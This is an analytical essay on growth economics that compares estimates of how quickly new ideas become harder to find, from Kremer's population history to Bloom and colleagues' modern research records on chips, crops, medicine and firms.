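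To study the timing of the Industrial Revolution, Jones calculates what fraction of output inventors must have received in each period for the model to match world population exactly, assuming 5% in the twentieth century. In the resulting simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between the first period (25,000 to 10,000 BC) and the twentieth century. This is the product of three increases: 108-fold from the larger population, fourfold from the help that earlier ideas gave to later ones, and 245-fold from the larger fraction paid to inventors. If that fraction had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, the rapid rise in income would have come more than 300 years later.

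However, in the calibration, better rewards don't explain the events around 1800. The implied fraction falls from 0.9% in the eighteenth century to 0.4% in the nineteenth, then jumps to 5% in the twentieth. It is zero in the seventeenth century because world population barely grew, although English productivity was already rising. The model also predicts that world income growth will peak around 2125, but Jones notes that it seems to have peaked in the 1960s.

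Jones has no direct evidence of what inventors received for most of this history. He chooses the fraction that makes the model fit the population figures, and since the equation multiplies this fraction by δ, a 245-fold rise in δ instead would fit them almost equally well. He gives historical reasons for thinking that property rights improved, but he gets the size of the effect by attributing to rewards whatever population and earlier ideas do not explain.

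The exercise is weak evidence about β for a similar reason. Jones chose 0.5 because a β much closer to zero would imply that inventors received about 5% of output around 5000 BC, as much as in the twentieth century. That share is implausibly high, but if δ was temporarily high among early farmers, a low β would fit the same population growth with a smaller share. Jones also reports that most of his results hardly change across the values of β he considers plausible.

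Research input can also rise because people are better educated. In Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1998), technological progress depends on both the size of the population and its average education. Faster progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more, which speeds up progress further. Galor and Weil use this feedback to explain how an economy could move from Malthusian stagnation to modern growth without any outside shock. During the transition, population growth absorbs only part of the growth in output.

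In the idea production function, R now measures people multiplied by their education, and β can stay the same throughout. Anyone who counts only people may mistake the effect of the extra education for a rise in δ. Education also strengthens the feedback from technology to research input, so growth can accelerate even after population growth slows.

The timing of the rise in education fits only partly. English literacy rose substantially in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which roughly matches growth starting in 1600. But *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Madsen, Ang and Banerjee, 2010) cites work by Galor that found little demand for skilled labour in the First Industrial Revolution and much more in the second, in the later nineteenth century. Education may therefore better explain why growth continued than why it accelerated around 1800. Productivity figures can't separate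 the effect of education from that of rewards to inventors, because both act through research input. Separating them would require records of schooling and of what inventors earned.

### Knowing why techniques work

Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, argues that growth before the Industrial Revolution was slow partly because people did not know why their techniques worked. They practised "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science, mining without geology". Most inventions came from luck, intuition or small improvements made on the job. In the eighteenth century, inventors increasingly drew on natural philosophy, practical mathematics and careful experiments. Mokyr calls the wider movement the Industrial Enlightenment. It included encyclopaedias, journals and learned societies that made scientific and practical knowledge easier to find.

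One of his examples is water power. Europeans had used it since the first century BC and improved it slowly for almost two thousand years. In the eighteenth century, engineers began to test designs systematically and analyse them mathematically, and improvements came much faster.

This explanation could involve a change in δ, β or both. Someone who understands a machine can rule out designs that will not work, so the same effort produces more improvements, which means δ is higher. Easier access to knowledge would also raise δ, and it might raise λ, because people who can read about each other's work are less likely to duplicate it.

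β would fall if understanding also made progress easier to sustain. A millwright working by trial and error eventually runs out of adjustments to try. A theory of how moving water transmits force can suggest entirely new designs, and tests of those designs can improve the theory. Research would still become harder as technology advanced, but less quickly than before.

The sudden improvement in water power fits a rise in δ better than a fall in β, which takes effect only gradually. But β may have fallen too, which we could check by looking at how long the faster growth lasted. A rise in δ produces a burst of growth that fades if β is above zero and research input is constant, but growth would hardly fade if β had fallen to near zero.

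England's productivity grew too slowly for this test to work. With constant research input, growth halves after 1/(β × initial growth rate) years. If growth starts at 0.2% a year, halving takes 500 years if β is 1 and about 170 years if β is 3, and a growing population would delay the halving further. A single rise in δ around 1600 could therefore have looked like a permanent change in returns for most of the period Bouscasse and colleagues study.

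Historians also disagree about how much science contributed. Mokyr accepts that the textile industry made remarkable progress with little help from science, apart from chlorine bleaching, and that inventors such as George Stephenson and Henry Cort had little or no formal training. Larry Epstein, whom he cites as a sceptic, gave more credit to technicians who travelled more and were better informed. That would still raise δ, but through the spread of craft knowledge rather than through science. Robert Allen instead explains the change through research input, arguing that high wages and cheap coal made inventing labour-saving machines unusually profitable in Britain.

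Mokyr's account is strongest for the period after 1750, so it explains why growth continued and accelerated better than it explains why growth began around 1600. Water power shows that better understanding can speed up progress in one field. To estimate the effect of better understanding on the whole economy, we would need to know how much effort inventors made before and after the change.

### Four centuries of British patents

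Madsen and colleagues try to measure that effort with British patent applications from 1620 to 2006. They use them to compare the semi-endogenous theory, in which β is above zero, with the Schumpeterian theory, in which β is zero for each kind of product but the number of products grows with the economy. Growth in the second theory is steady if research keeps pace with the workforce. They conclude that the British record strongly supports the Schumpeterian theory, which would mean that β was zero for each kind of product throughout the Industrial Revolution.

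Madsen and colleagues first looked for stable long-run relationships. If growth is steady and β is above zero, patents and productivity should rise together in a fixed relation, after allowing for land and capital. They usually found several relations where the theory predicts one, and the coefficients on patents sometimes had the wrong sign. If β is zero, patents should instead rise in proportion to the workforce. They found a stable relation between these two, but patents rose by 2.2% to 3.3% for each 1% rise in the workforce, depending on the period, rather than the predicted 1%. Patents per worker rose for most of the first three centuries and levelled off only around 1890.

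Madsen and colleagues then examined growth over five-year intervals. Labour productivity grew faster when there were more patents per worker, but faster growth in the number of patents made no significant difference. The Schumpeterian theory predicts both results. The evidence is weakest for the Industrial Revolution itself, because the period from 1760 to 1850 contains few five-year intervals. In the basic regression for those years, patents per worker had no statistically significant effect. When they added other possible causes of growth, the estimated effect became significant but also four times as large.

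The more serious problem is that the case against a positive β assumes steady growth. Semi-endogenous theory predicts that growth follows changes in research input only on a steady path. Away from that path, growth also depends on the level of research, and β slows growth only as technology accumulates. By Madsen and colleagues' own figures, labour productivity grew by 0.07% a year from 1620 to 1825 and by 1.28% a year from 1825 to 1890, so Britain was far from a steady path.

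Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity roughly doubled between 1600 and 1850. If β was 0.5, that doubling would have lowered growth by only about 30%, an effect that the large rise in patenting could easily have hidden. The results are therefore compatible with a β of zero, but they don't rule out a moderately positive one.

Madsen and colleagues provide stronger evidence about why incomes rose slowly. They estimate that between 1620–1760 and 1761–1850, more patents per worker added 1.6 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, while faster population growth subtracted 2.5 points. Bouscasse and colleagues likewise find that population growth held wages down in the late eighteenth century while productivity was rising. Stagnant wages in those years are therefore weak evidence that people had stopped finding useful ideas.

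The exact contributions of patents and population are less reliable. Their combined predicted effect was a 3.3 percentage point rise in annual growth from 1760–1850 to 1851–1915, but growth rose by 1.1 points.

### Do patents measure research?

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of innovation because applying was expensive, some inventors preferred secrecy, and a count gives the steam engine the same weight as a trivial gadget. Madsen and colleagues reply that famous inventions became useful only through many smaller improvements, which inventors could also patent. For example, the cost of steam power per horsepower fell from £30 to £2.50 in less than a century.

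They also cite two studies to defend the counts. Richard Sullivan found no sign that inventors within particular industries had become more likely to patent. Zorina Khan and Kenneth Sokoloff found that 87% of Britain's great inventors between 1750 and 1930 held patents. The second finding gives the counts only limited support, because an inventor who held one patent may have left other inventions unpatented.

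Madsen and colleagues add that errors in the counts probably make the effect of research look smaller than it was. This is right if the errors are random, but if inventors gradually became more willing to patent, research would appear to have grown faster than it did and might seem to explain growth that had other causes. Sullivan's evidence makes such a shift less likely, though it would be hard to rule out over four centuries.

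Even a perfect count of patents might not measure research effort, because a patent records an idea that someone has already found. Madsen and colleagues rely on evidence that patents rise in proportion to research spending, but nobody recorded research spending in the seventeenth or eighteenth century. If patents measure ideas instead of effort, the link between patents and growth shows only that more ideas brought more growth. It doesn't show how much effort each idea took, which we would need to know to estimate β.

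## What do modern research records show?

The United States has statistics on both research spending and productivity growth since the 1930s, so economists can calculate β without guessing how many people were looking for ideas. Bloom and colleagues calculated it for the whole economy, computer chips, four crops and a large sample of companies. Research productivity fell in almost every case, but their values of β range from below zero to above 7.

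### How they count researchers and ideas

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy (2023), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? A Short Review of the Evidence*, gives an example. An industry that spent $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, could have hired 1,000 scientists. If it spent $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000, its research effort had not changed.

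Research spending divided by wages differs from a headcount because it includes spending on equipment and materials and gives less weight to less able researchers, who tend to earn less. Wages rise with technology, so a fixed team of researchers costs more each year even after inflation. Dividing by prices instead would count that increase as extra effort, and research productivity would seem to fall even in an economy where β was zero.

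Idea output is the annual percentage growth of the measure used for the technology level in each case. With λ set at 1, β is the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth of technology. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

### From the whole economy to single firms

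For the whole economy, research input is measured as investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. This input rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. Over the same period, the level of TFP roughly tripled. Since 3 to the power of 3.4 is about 42, β is about 3.4.

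American firms also use foreign ideas, so American research may be too narrow a measure of research input. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and the mid-2010s. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fall in research productivity is similar or larger when researchers in other countries are counted.

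The combined research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The size of the rise depends heavily on which research is counted. It is only eightfold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 347-fold for Intel alone, because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. But chips improved so quickly that these choices hardly affect β, which is 0.14 with the patent weighting and 0.39 for Intel alone.

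Crop research is harder to match to its results. Bloom and colleagues used yield per acre because yield per farmer depends on tractors as well as seeds. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed rose 23-fold, but research on corn seed and crop protection (including pesticides and herbicides) together rose only 5.3-fold. For cotton, including crop protection changes a 3.4% annual fall in research productivity to a 1.3% annual rise.

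"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the number of scientific publications to measure medical research, because it had no record of spending by disease. Each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one year in 2006. For heart disease, research productivity fell 25-fold between 1968 and 2011 if only trials are counted, and fivefold if all publications are. It is hard to know which count better reflects the effort that went into treatment. The number of new drugs approved by American regulators showed little trend from 1970 to 2015, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold.

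Bloom and colleagues measured companies' research output by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. Among the 469 listed firms they could follow across three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell by a factor of nine on average. It rose in 12% of the firms and stayed roughly constant in only 4%. In the published version of the paper, they added official data on manufacturers, where research productivity fell by 7.8% a year. It fell by 6% a year when they counted scientists instead of dividing research spending by wages.

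Company data are the weakest of these sources for estimating β. Sales growth usually slows as a company matures, even if its researchers still find new ideas easily, and a company can grow by taking customers from a rival without improving technology overall. Clancy adds that a firm may profit simply by entering a larger market. Still, he cites work by Boeing and Hünermund that found the same pattern among German and Chinese firms as among American ones.

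### The values of β

The table gives the estimates from the 2017 working paper and a set from the 2019 appendix. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the pay of a researcher of fixed ability may have risen faster than average graduate earnings. The appendix therefore assumes that researchers' wages grew one percentage point a year faster than those earnings, which lowers the estimated growth of research effort. A dash marks a case that the 2017 paper did not include.

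| Case | Years | β, 2017 | β with faster wage growth, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Chips, transistor count | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | – | 0.3 |
| Agriculture, TFP, American research | 1970–2007 | – | 1.6 |
| Agriculture, TFP, global research | 1980–2010 | – | 2.7 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
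| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Firms, sales | 3 decades | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Firms, stock-market value | 3 decades | 0.9 | 0.8 |
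| Firms, employment | 3 decades | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, sales per worker | 3 decades | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Medicine is missing because Bloom and colleagues measured its output in years of life, not percentage growth. Figures in the appendix to the version published in 2020 imply a β of about 3.1 for the whole economy before the wage adjustment, slightly below the 2017 figure of 3.4.

These estimates fix λ at 1. If λ is 0.75, duplication of effort accounts for some of the fall in research productivity, and β is about 2.7 for the economy and 0.15 for chips. Both values fall by a similar proportion, so the contrast remains.

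The negative value for cotton would mean that each improvement made the next one easier. More likely, cotton yields rose for reasons other than the research counted here, since farmers' choices, pests and weather also affect them. We should therefore be cautious about the other crop estimates too. The corn estimate falls from 7.2 to 4.5 just from including pesticide research.

### Constant gains or constant growth?

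In these calculations, research productivity stays constant only if a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, DeLong (2017) asked why that should be the benchmark. We could instead ask whether a fixed number of researchers keeps adding the same amount to technology.

Clancy illustrates the difference with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Researchers were therefore adding as much corn per acre each year at the end as at the beginning. But 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of 100 and 1% of 150, so research productivity fell by a third by Bloom and colleagues' definition.

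In the idea production function, if constant effort produces constant absolute gains, then β is 1 (assuming λ is also 1). People who disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find may therefore agree on the value of β and differ only over whether a value between 0 and 1 counts as "getting harder".

We can also calculate how much of the decline comes from the choice of benchmark. American TFP roughly tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold. If β were 1, research productivity would have fallen only threefold. The remaining fall of about 14-fold is a decline in the absolute gain per researcher. For chips, by contrast, β is 0.2, and each researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971.

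In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues use chips to argue that whether research productivity rose or fell depends entirely on the unit in which ideas are counted. The number of transistors added each year was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if an idea is a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if an idea is a fixed percentage increase in their number. The arithmetic is right and gives good reason to distrust headlines about ideas running out. But both figures describe the same history and imply the same β if we measure technology by transistor count in both cases.

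Growth economists use the percentage benchmark because they want to explain why income per person keeps growing by a similar percentage. It suits that question, but constant absolute gains don't mean that research is failing. Guzey and colleagues add that crop yields, and American TFP itself, have not grown exponentially. However, a straight line in the output series would establish a β of 1 only if research effort had also been constant, and for the economy it rose 23-fold.

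Estimates of β for corn depend heavily on that condition. Clancy's example uses all American agricultural research, which barely grew, and gives a β of about 1. Bloom and colleagues use only corn research, which grew at least fivefold over a somewhat longer period, and get 4.5 or more. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how much research on other crops also helps corn, which neither calculation measures.

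### Do the case studies measure ideas consistently?

Guzey and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to the medical results. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement for chips and crops but as a fixed number of years of life for diseases, because American life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line since 1950. If economists choose the unit so that past progress looks steady, idea output will be roughly constant by construction, and research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises, regardless of how much patients' health improved.

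They recalculated one of the medical cases in other units. With percentage improvements, research productivity still fell, but only by a factor of 1.9. With a logarithmic unit, it rose by a factor of 1.2, but this result largely follows from the unit's built-in assumption that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the year before. The medical cases are best read as evidence about how much research an extra year of life requires, since we can't use them to get a β that is comparable with other fields.

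The published paper gives a general reply to objections about measurement. Research effort in most of its cases doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate would have had to double equally often for research productivity to have stayed constant. For the whole economy, growth would have had to be 23 times as fast in the early 2000s as in the 1930s, rising from, say, 1.5% a year to about 35%. A fixed error in the growth rate, such as missing one percentage point every year, is far too small to close this gap.

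This reply is convincing for the claim that research productivity has fallen, but less so for the exact value of β. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the slowdown in American TFP since 2000 to consumers buying more services and workers moving less often between places. These changes have little to do with technology. If we ignored the slowdown in TFP altogether, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, but β would be lower.

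### More products, with the same research on each

Another challenge comes from the Schumpeterian theory that Madsen and colleagues favoured for Britain, in which new products absorb the additional researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, 10 on each. If both numbers later double, each product still has 10 researchers and improves at the same rate. Research has doubled but growth has not increased, so a calculation for the whole economy would wrongly suggest that ideas had become harder to find.

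Bloom and colleagues collected their records of chips and crops mainly to test this theory. Research on each of these products rose several-fold, but growth did not rise with it. The company data show that research effort also rose within the average firm. Despite their weaknesses, these data are relevant because a supporter of the theory might count "chips" as many products, one for each firm.

Supporters have also tested the theory on whole economies, as Madsen and colleagues did with British patents. They usually approximate research per product by research per worker or by research as a share of output. For the United States, the result depends on what counts as research. The population grew about 2.5-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. If the number of products grew as fast, research per product rose roughly ninefold by the broad measure Bloom and colleagues used, and under the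 theory growth should have risen ninefold too.

The theory fits much better when research is measured by formal R&D alone, which has stayed between about 2% and 3.5% of American output since around 1960. It predicts the constant research per product and fairly steady growth seen over this period. But the semi-endogenous theory can also explain these decades, because total research grew throughout. The product records are therefore better evidence than the economy-wide tests and, except for cotton, they favour a β above zero within each product.

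Guzey and colleagues argue that technology advances mainly through new kinds of products, such as cars rather than faster horses, so studies of existing products would miss most of the progress. Bloom and colleagues answer with the economy-wide figures, which should include the gains from new products to the extent that TFP captures them. If all growth came from new products, the 41-fold fall in research productivity would apply to the research that invents them.

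They acknowledge that β for new products could still be zero if all the extra research went into improving old products while the number of people inventing new ones stayed constant. They consider this unlikely because no existing growth model explains why a growing population would keep that number fixed. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on models, and they did not measure how much research goes into new products.

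### Rising returns in manufacturing

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* also leaves unexplained why firms keep spending more on research if it has become so much less productive. *The Rising Returns to R&D: Ideas Are Not Getting Harder to Find* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, offers an answer. It estimates that the percentage gain in a firm's productivity from 1% more R&D has risen sharply, as has the return on an additional dollar.

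According to the working paper, ideas must also be losing their value faster. This is consistent with a separate estimate that shows a sharp rise in "technological rivalry", in which one firm's innovation makes another's technology obsolete. Individual firms may therefore gain more from research while the industry gains less.

Suppose, for example, that a year's research once improved firms' products by 3% but made one percentage point of earlier improvements worthless, so the industry's productivity grew by 2%. Later, the same amount of research improves products by 5% but makes four points worthless, so productivity grows by 1%. An economist who compares firms that do more research with firms that do less will correctly find that returns have risen, while one who divides the industry's growth by its research will correctly find that research productivity has halved.

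The idea production function has no term for obsolescence, so a rise in obsolescence could easily look like a high β. If the working paper is correct, some of the β in the table reflects how quickly innovations replace each other rather than how hard they are to find. But the paper covers only manufacturing and infers the faster obsolescence from how returns behave. It also doesn't contradict the result that growth now takes more research. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in official data on American manufacturing as well, because they divided each firm's growth by its research instead of estimating what additional research earns.

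Private returns can also rise without rivalry if markets grow. A 1% cut in costs saves $1 million for a firm that spends $100 million on production and $10 million for a firm ten times as large. Even if the cut takes five times as much research as before, the larger firm's return per dollar of research is twice as high. Bloom and colleagues give a similar explanation for chips, where demand grew so fast that it was worth paying for ever more research.

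### Are ideas scarcer, or do they add less growth?

Growth per researcher is the number of ideas per researcher multiplied by the growth each idea brings, but all these calculations treat economic growth as if it were a direct count of ideas. If either quantity halves, research productivity also halves, and we can't tell from the usual β which one fell.

Patent counts give mixed evidence on whether ideas have become harder to find or each idea now adds less to growth. Bloom and colleagues cite Zvi Griliches's 1994 summary of work that found a fall in patents per dollar of research. Since the 1980s, however, the number of American patents granted each year has more than doubled, while research effort, by Bloom and colleagues' measure, rose only 1.7-fold. Ideas may have become easier to find in those decades while each added less to growth, or firms may have patented smaller ideas.

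Clancy reviews several measures that come closer to counting scientific ideas. The number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has since risen slightly. Staša Milojević counted distinct phrases in equally large samples of paper titles and found that the number grew from 1900 until about 2005 and then fell. The share of Nobel Prizes for work from the previous 20 years dropped from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about half. Each measure has problems. The Nobel share, for instance, may have dropped just because prize committees have a longer backlog of older work to reward. But together the measures don't suggest that the same effort now produces more scientific ideas.

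### Has β been stable since the 1930s?

Bloom and colleagues report how far research productivity fell over several parts of the period, so we can calculate a separate β for each. For the table below, we assume that technology grew by 1.5% a year throughout, roughly the average, and that λ is 1.

| Period | Fall in research productivity | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 5.1-fold | 3.6 |
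| 1960s to 1980s | 4.7-fold | 5.2 |
| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 1.6 |

These values vary widely, but they are also unreliable. TFP growth slowed abruptly in the 1970s, which raises the estimate for the middle period. A fall in δ, or some cause outside research, would explain such a sudden change better than a higher β. In the 1990s, TFP growth recovered so strongly that research productivity rose slightly, which would make β negative for that decade. An average over 70 years smooths out these swings, and we can't tell from it whether the underlying β changed.

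The trend in drug research also reversed. Approvals relative to research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then roughly doubled by 2014. If λ is 1, a constant β above zero can't produce that rise on its own, because the stock of knowledge was still growing. Either δ rose or approvals are a poor measure of progress.

The differences between fields are much better established than any change over time. Corn's β is at least 19 times that of chips in every version of the table, and λ can't explain a gap that wide unless λ also varies greatly between fields. Whatever their cause, these differences complicate any comparison of eras, because the β for a whole economy depends partly on which fields its researchers work in. The economy's β could fall as research shifts from crops to chips, even if β stayed the same in both fields.

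## Do the estimates agree once they are put on the same footing?

Kremer calculated one pair of exponents for all of human history, and it implies that r is 2. The American record since the 1930s implies that r is about 0.3. Both figures come from growth in the twentieth century, so the sixfold gap between them doesn't show that the returns to research have fallen since ancient times. Most of the gap comes from what each calculation counts as research.

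### Kremer's joint solution

Ancient population figures can't separate λ from β, since they show only how much population growth rises with population. Kremer therefore added an equation for modern growth, an idea he credits to the economist Robert Lucas.

For the Malthusian period, he took population growth to be proportional to population, which requires

λ − s × β = 1

where s is land's share of output. For the modern period, he assumed that growth is steady and that research input grows with population:

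growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of population

He put technology growth at 2% a year, population growth in the leading economies at 1%, and s at one third. The modern equation then gives λ = 2β. Substituting this into the Malthusian equation gives 2β − β/3 = 1, so β is 3/5 and λ is 6/5. In his notation, φ is 2/5 and ψ is 6/5. Since λ is above 1, doubling the number of people more than doubles the flow of ideas.

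The ratio of 2 comes entirely from the modern equation. Once we know that ratio, the ancient evidence determines only how large the two exponents are, so an r of 2 does not measure the returns among foragers or farmers. The calculation also can't be used to test whether the exponents stayed the same, because it assumes they did.

### From 2 to 0.3

Over the roughly 70 years from the 1930s to the early 2000s, American TFP roughly tripled (1.6% a year), the population grew about 2.5-fold (1.3% a year), and research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, rose 23-fold (4.5% a year). We can use these growth rates to replace Kremer's assumptions one at a time.

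| Assumptions | Growth of technology | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's figures | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| With actual American population growth | 2% | 1.3% | 1.5 |
| With measured TFP growth as well | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| With research effort in place of population | 1.6% | 4.5% | 0.35 |

The last step accounts for about 70% of the gap on a log scale. The usual modern figure is slightly below 0.35 because TFP growth slowed over the period, and a formula for steady growth ignores that slowdown. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a value of 0.32 from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, in which β is 3.1.

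Population is a good measure of research input only if people devote a constant share of their effort to finding ideas. In the United States, research effort per person rose about ninefold, so a calculation based on population wrongly attributes to population growth the ideas that came from moving more people into research. Jones raised this problem in 2002, when he argued that American growth could look steady while the economy was far from its steady path. His later accounting attributes only a small part of total growth to population growth, but it uses an r of about one third, so it isn't independent evidence for a low r. It does show how a low r is compatible with decades of 2% growth, and why dividing 2% by population growth overstates r.

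However, 0.35 may be too low, because official figures for research spending leave out the work of people who improve tools and methods while doing other jobs. If Americans in the 1930s put four times as much effort into such tinkering as into formal research, and tinkering then grew only as fast as the population, total effort would have risen 6.6-fold instead of 23-fold, and r would be about 0.6. Nobody has measured how much tinkering there was, but it could not raise r above 1.2 if it grew at least as fast as the population.

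The modern estimate also depends on how economists convert research spending into research input. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) divided research spending by consumer prices instead of wages, to suit a model in which research uses up goods and services. This raised β from 3.1 to 4.0 and so lowered r to 0.25.

Kremer's method is very sensitive to these choices. If population growth is proportional to population, his two equations give β = 1/(r − s) and λ = r/(r − s). The table shows the results for other values of r and s.

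| r in the modern era | Land share of one third | Land share of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | β = 0.6, λ = 1.2 | β = 0.5, λ = 1.1 |
| 1.2 | β = 1.2, λ = 1.4 | β = 0.9, λ = 1.1 |
| 0.32 | no solution with β above zero | β = 4.5, λ = 1.5 |

With an r of 0.32 and Kremer's land share, no pair of positive exponents satisfies both equations. A lower land share allows a solution, but β is then more than seven times the value Kremer found. The elasticity of population growth matters too. If it was 0.5 instead of 1, which is close to the main estimate for farmers, Kremer's own r and land share give a β of 0.3 and a λ of 0.6. His exponents are therefore best read as one pair that could fit all of history, not as an estimate.

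### The unit of technology

r also depends on the unit in which we measure technology, as the earlier example of A and A² showed. More generally, if B = A^k, then B grows k times as fast as A, and

growth rate of B = k × δ × R^λ × B^(−β/k)

Switching from A to B leaves λ unchanged, divides β by k and multiplies r by k.

This can easily distort a comparison of eras. In a Malthusian economy, an archaeologist might measure technology by the number of people a square kilometre can feed. If land's share is one third, that number rises with the cube of A, so k is 3. An r of 1 measured in TFP becomes an r of 3 measured in people fed. Comparing this figure with a modern r of 0.3 would give a tenfold fall, when the real difference was about threefold.

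Kremer's A and modern TFP are much closer than that. Both multiply output, so a 1% rise in either gives 1% more output from the same inputs. But Kremer's simplest model has no capital, so its A also includes the extra output from machines that better technology makes worth building. If capital's share of output is 0.3, as in an example where Kremer does include it, A in the simplest model grows 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast as TFP. Measured TFP growth of 1.6% then becomes 2.2%, close to the 2% he assumed. The modern r rises from 0.32 to about 0.46, so the difference in units explains only a small part of the gap.

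Some comparisons don't depend on the unit. Whether a Malthusian economy speeds up as it grows depends on whether r is greater than land's share. Switching from A to B changes r and the exponent that links population to technology by the same factor, so the answer is the same in any unit.

### The same research input in every era

We have no figures for research spending among foragers or farmers, so a like-for-like comparison has to use the whole population as research input in every era. The table does this with λ set to 1. In the modern era, TFP growth fell by a factor of 1.8 while the population rose 2.5-fold, so TFP growth per person fell 4.5-fold. Technology tripled over the same period, which gives a β of about 1.4.

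| Era | β with a land share of one third | β with a land share of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Farming | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| England, 1705 to 1835 | about 0 | about 0 |
| United States, 1930s to early 2000s | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The same, with research effort as the input | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With a land share of one third, the modern estimate lies between the foraging and farming estimates, and the differences are well within the uncertainty of the ancient data. On this footing, there is no sign that the difficulty of finding ideas has grown faster in the modern era than it did before industry.

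But this agreement is weak evidence for a constant β, partly because it disappears if land's share was one tenth. Using population to measure research effort also hides changes in effort per person. In the United States, effort per person rose ninefold, and leaving this out lowers the estimated β from 3.4 to 1.4. If effort per person also rose among early farmers, perhaps because towns could support more specialised craftsmen, their true β was higher than 1.6. We can't correct for this without knowing how early farmers spent their time.

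England during the Industrial Revolution doesn't fit the pattern. In Bouscasse and colleagues' series, productivity growth rose by about the same factor as the population between 1705 and 1835, which implies a β of about zero, or about −1 if land remained as important as before. It seems more likely that research effort per person or δ rose than that advances stopped making further progress harder for a century and then began to do so again. The estimate is also very sensitive to the population figures. If the population had grown threefold instead of 2.5-fold, β would be about 0.5 instead of zero.

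### Modern exponents in a Malthusian economy

We can also test directly whether the returns are constant by assuming that the modern exponents held in the past. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the elasticity of population growth with respect to population is 1 − 3.1s, where s is the land share. With a land share of one third, the elasticity is −0.03, so population growth hardly changes as population rises. With a land share of one tenth, it is 0.69, so growth accelerates strongly. The table compares both predictions with Kremer's population figures.

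| Span, by the start of each interval | Actual rise in growth rate | Predicted, land share of one third | Predicted, land share of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to AD 1700 | 1,100-fold | falls by a quarter | 350-fold |
| 1,000,000 to 25,000 BC | 10-fold | falls by a tenth | 10-fold |
| 5000 BC to AD 1700 | 10-fold | falls by 15% | 28-fold |

With the lower land share, the modern exponents reproduce the acceleration among foragers almost exactly. They overstate it among farmers, but wars and epidemics held population growth down then. Over the whole span, the prediction is too low by a factor of about three. The sudden rise in growth at the start of farming would more than make up the difference. A constant β of about 3 is therefore compatible with the long acceleration, but only if land's share was well below 0.32, the value at which the acceleration stops.

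It may not have been that low. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate, but he uses one tenth only to illustrate how capital changes the result. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate the corresponding figure for England before 1760 at 0.54. With a β of 3.1, that would make the elasticity about −0.7, so a larger population would have meant much slower growth. For growth to accelerate as it did among foragers, λ would have to be about 2.4, meaning that twice as many people produce more than five times as many ideas. This is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If England was typical of earlier economies, and population size was the main reason for the acceleration, then β was lower in the past than it is now.

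### Could the exponents have changed?

In Kremer's extreme example, φ is about 4 (β about −3) and population size has no effect on invention. Modern growth shows that this can't be true of all history, but φ might have been about 4 until recently and below 1 since then. Kremer accepts that growth figures over time can't rule that out.

He rejects the idea for several reasons. It is more complicated than a theory in which research needs people. It also doesn't explain why, among isolated regions, those with more land and therefore more people had more advanced technology by 1500. Finally, it requires φ to have fallen just as systematic science was replacing tinkering, when he would expect each discovery to help the next one more.

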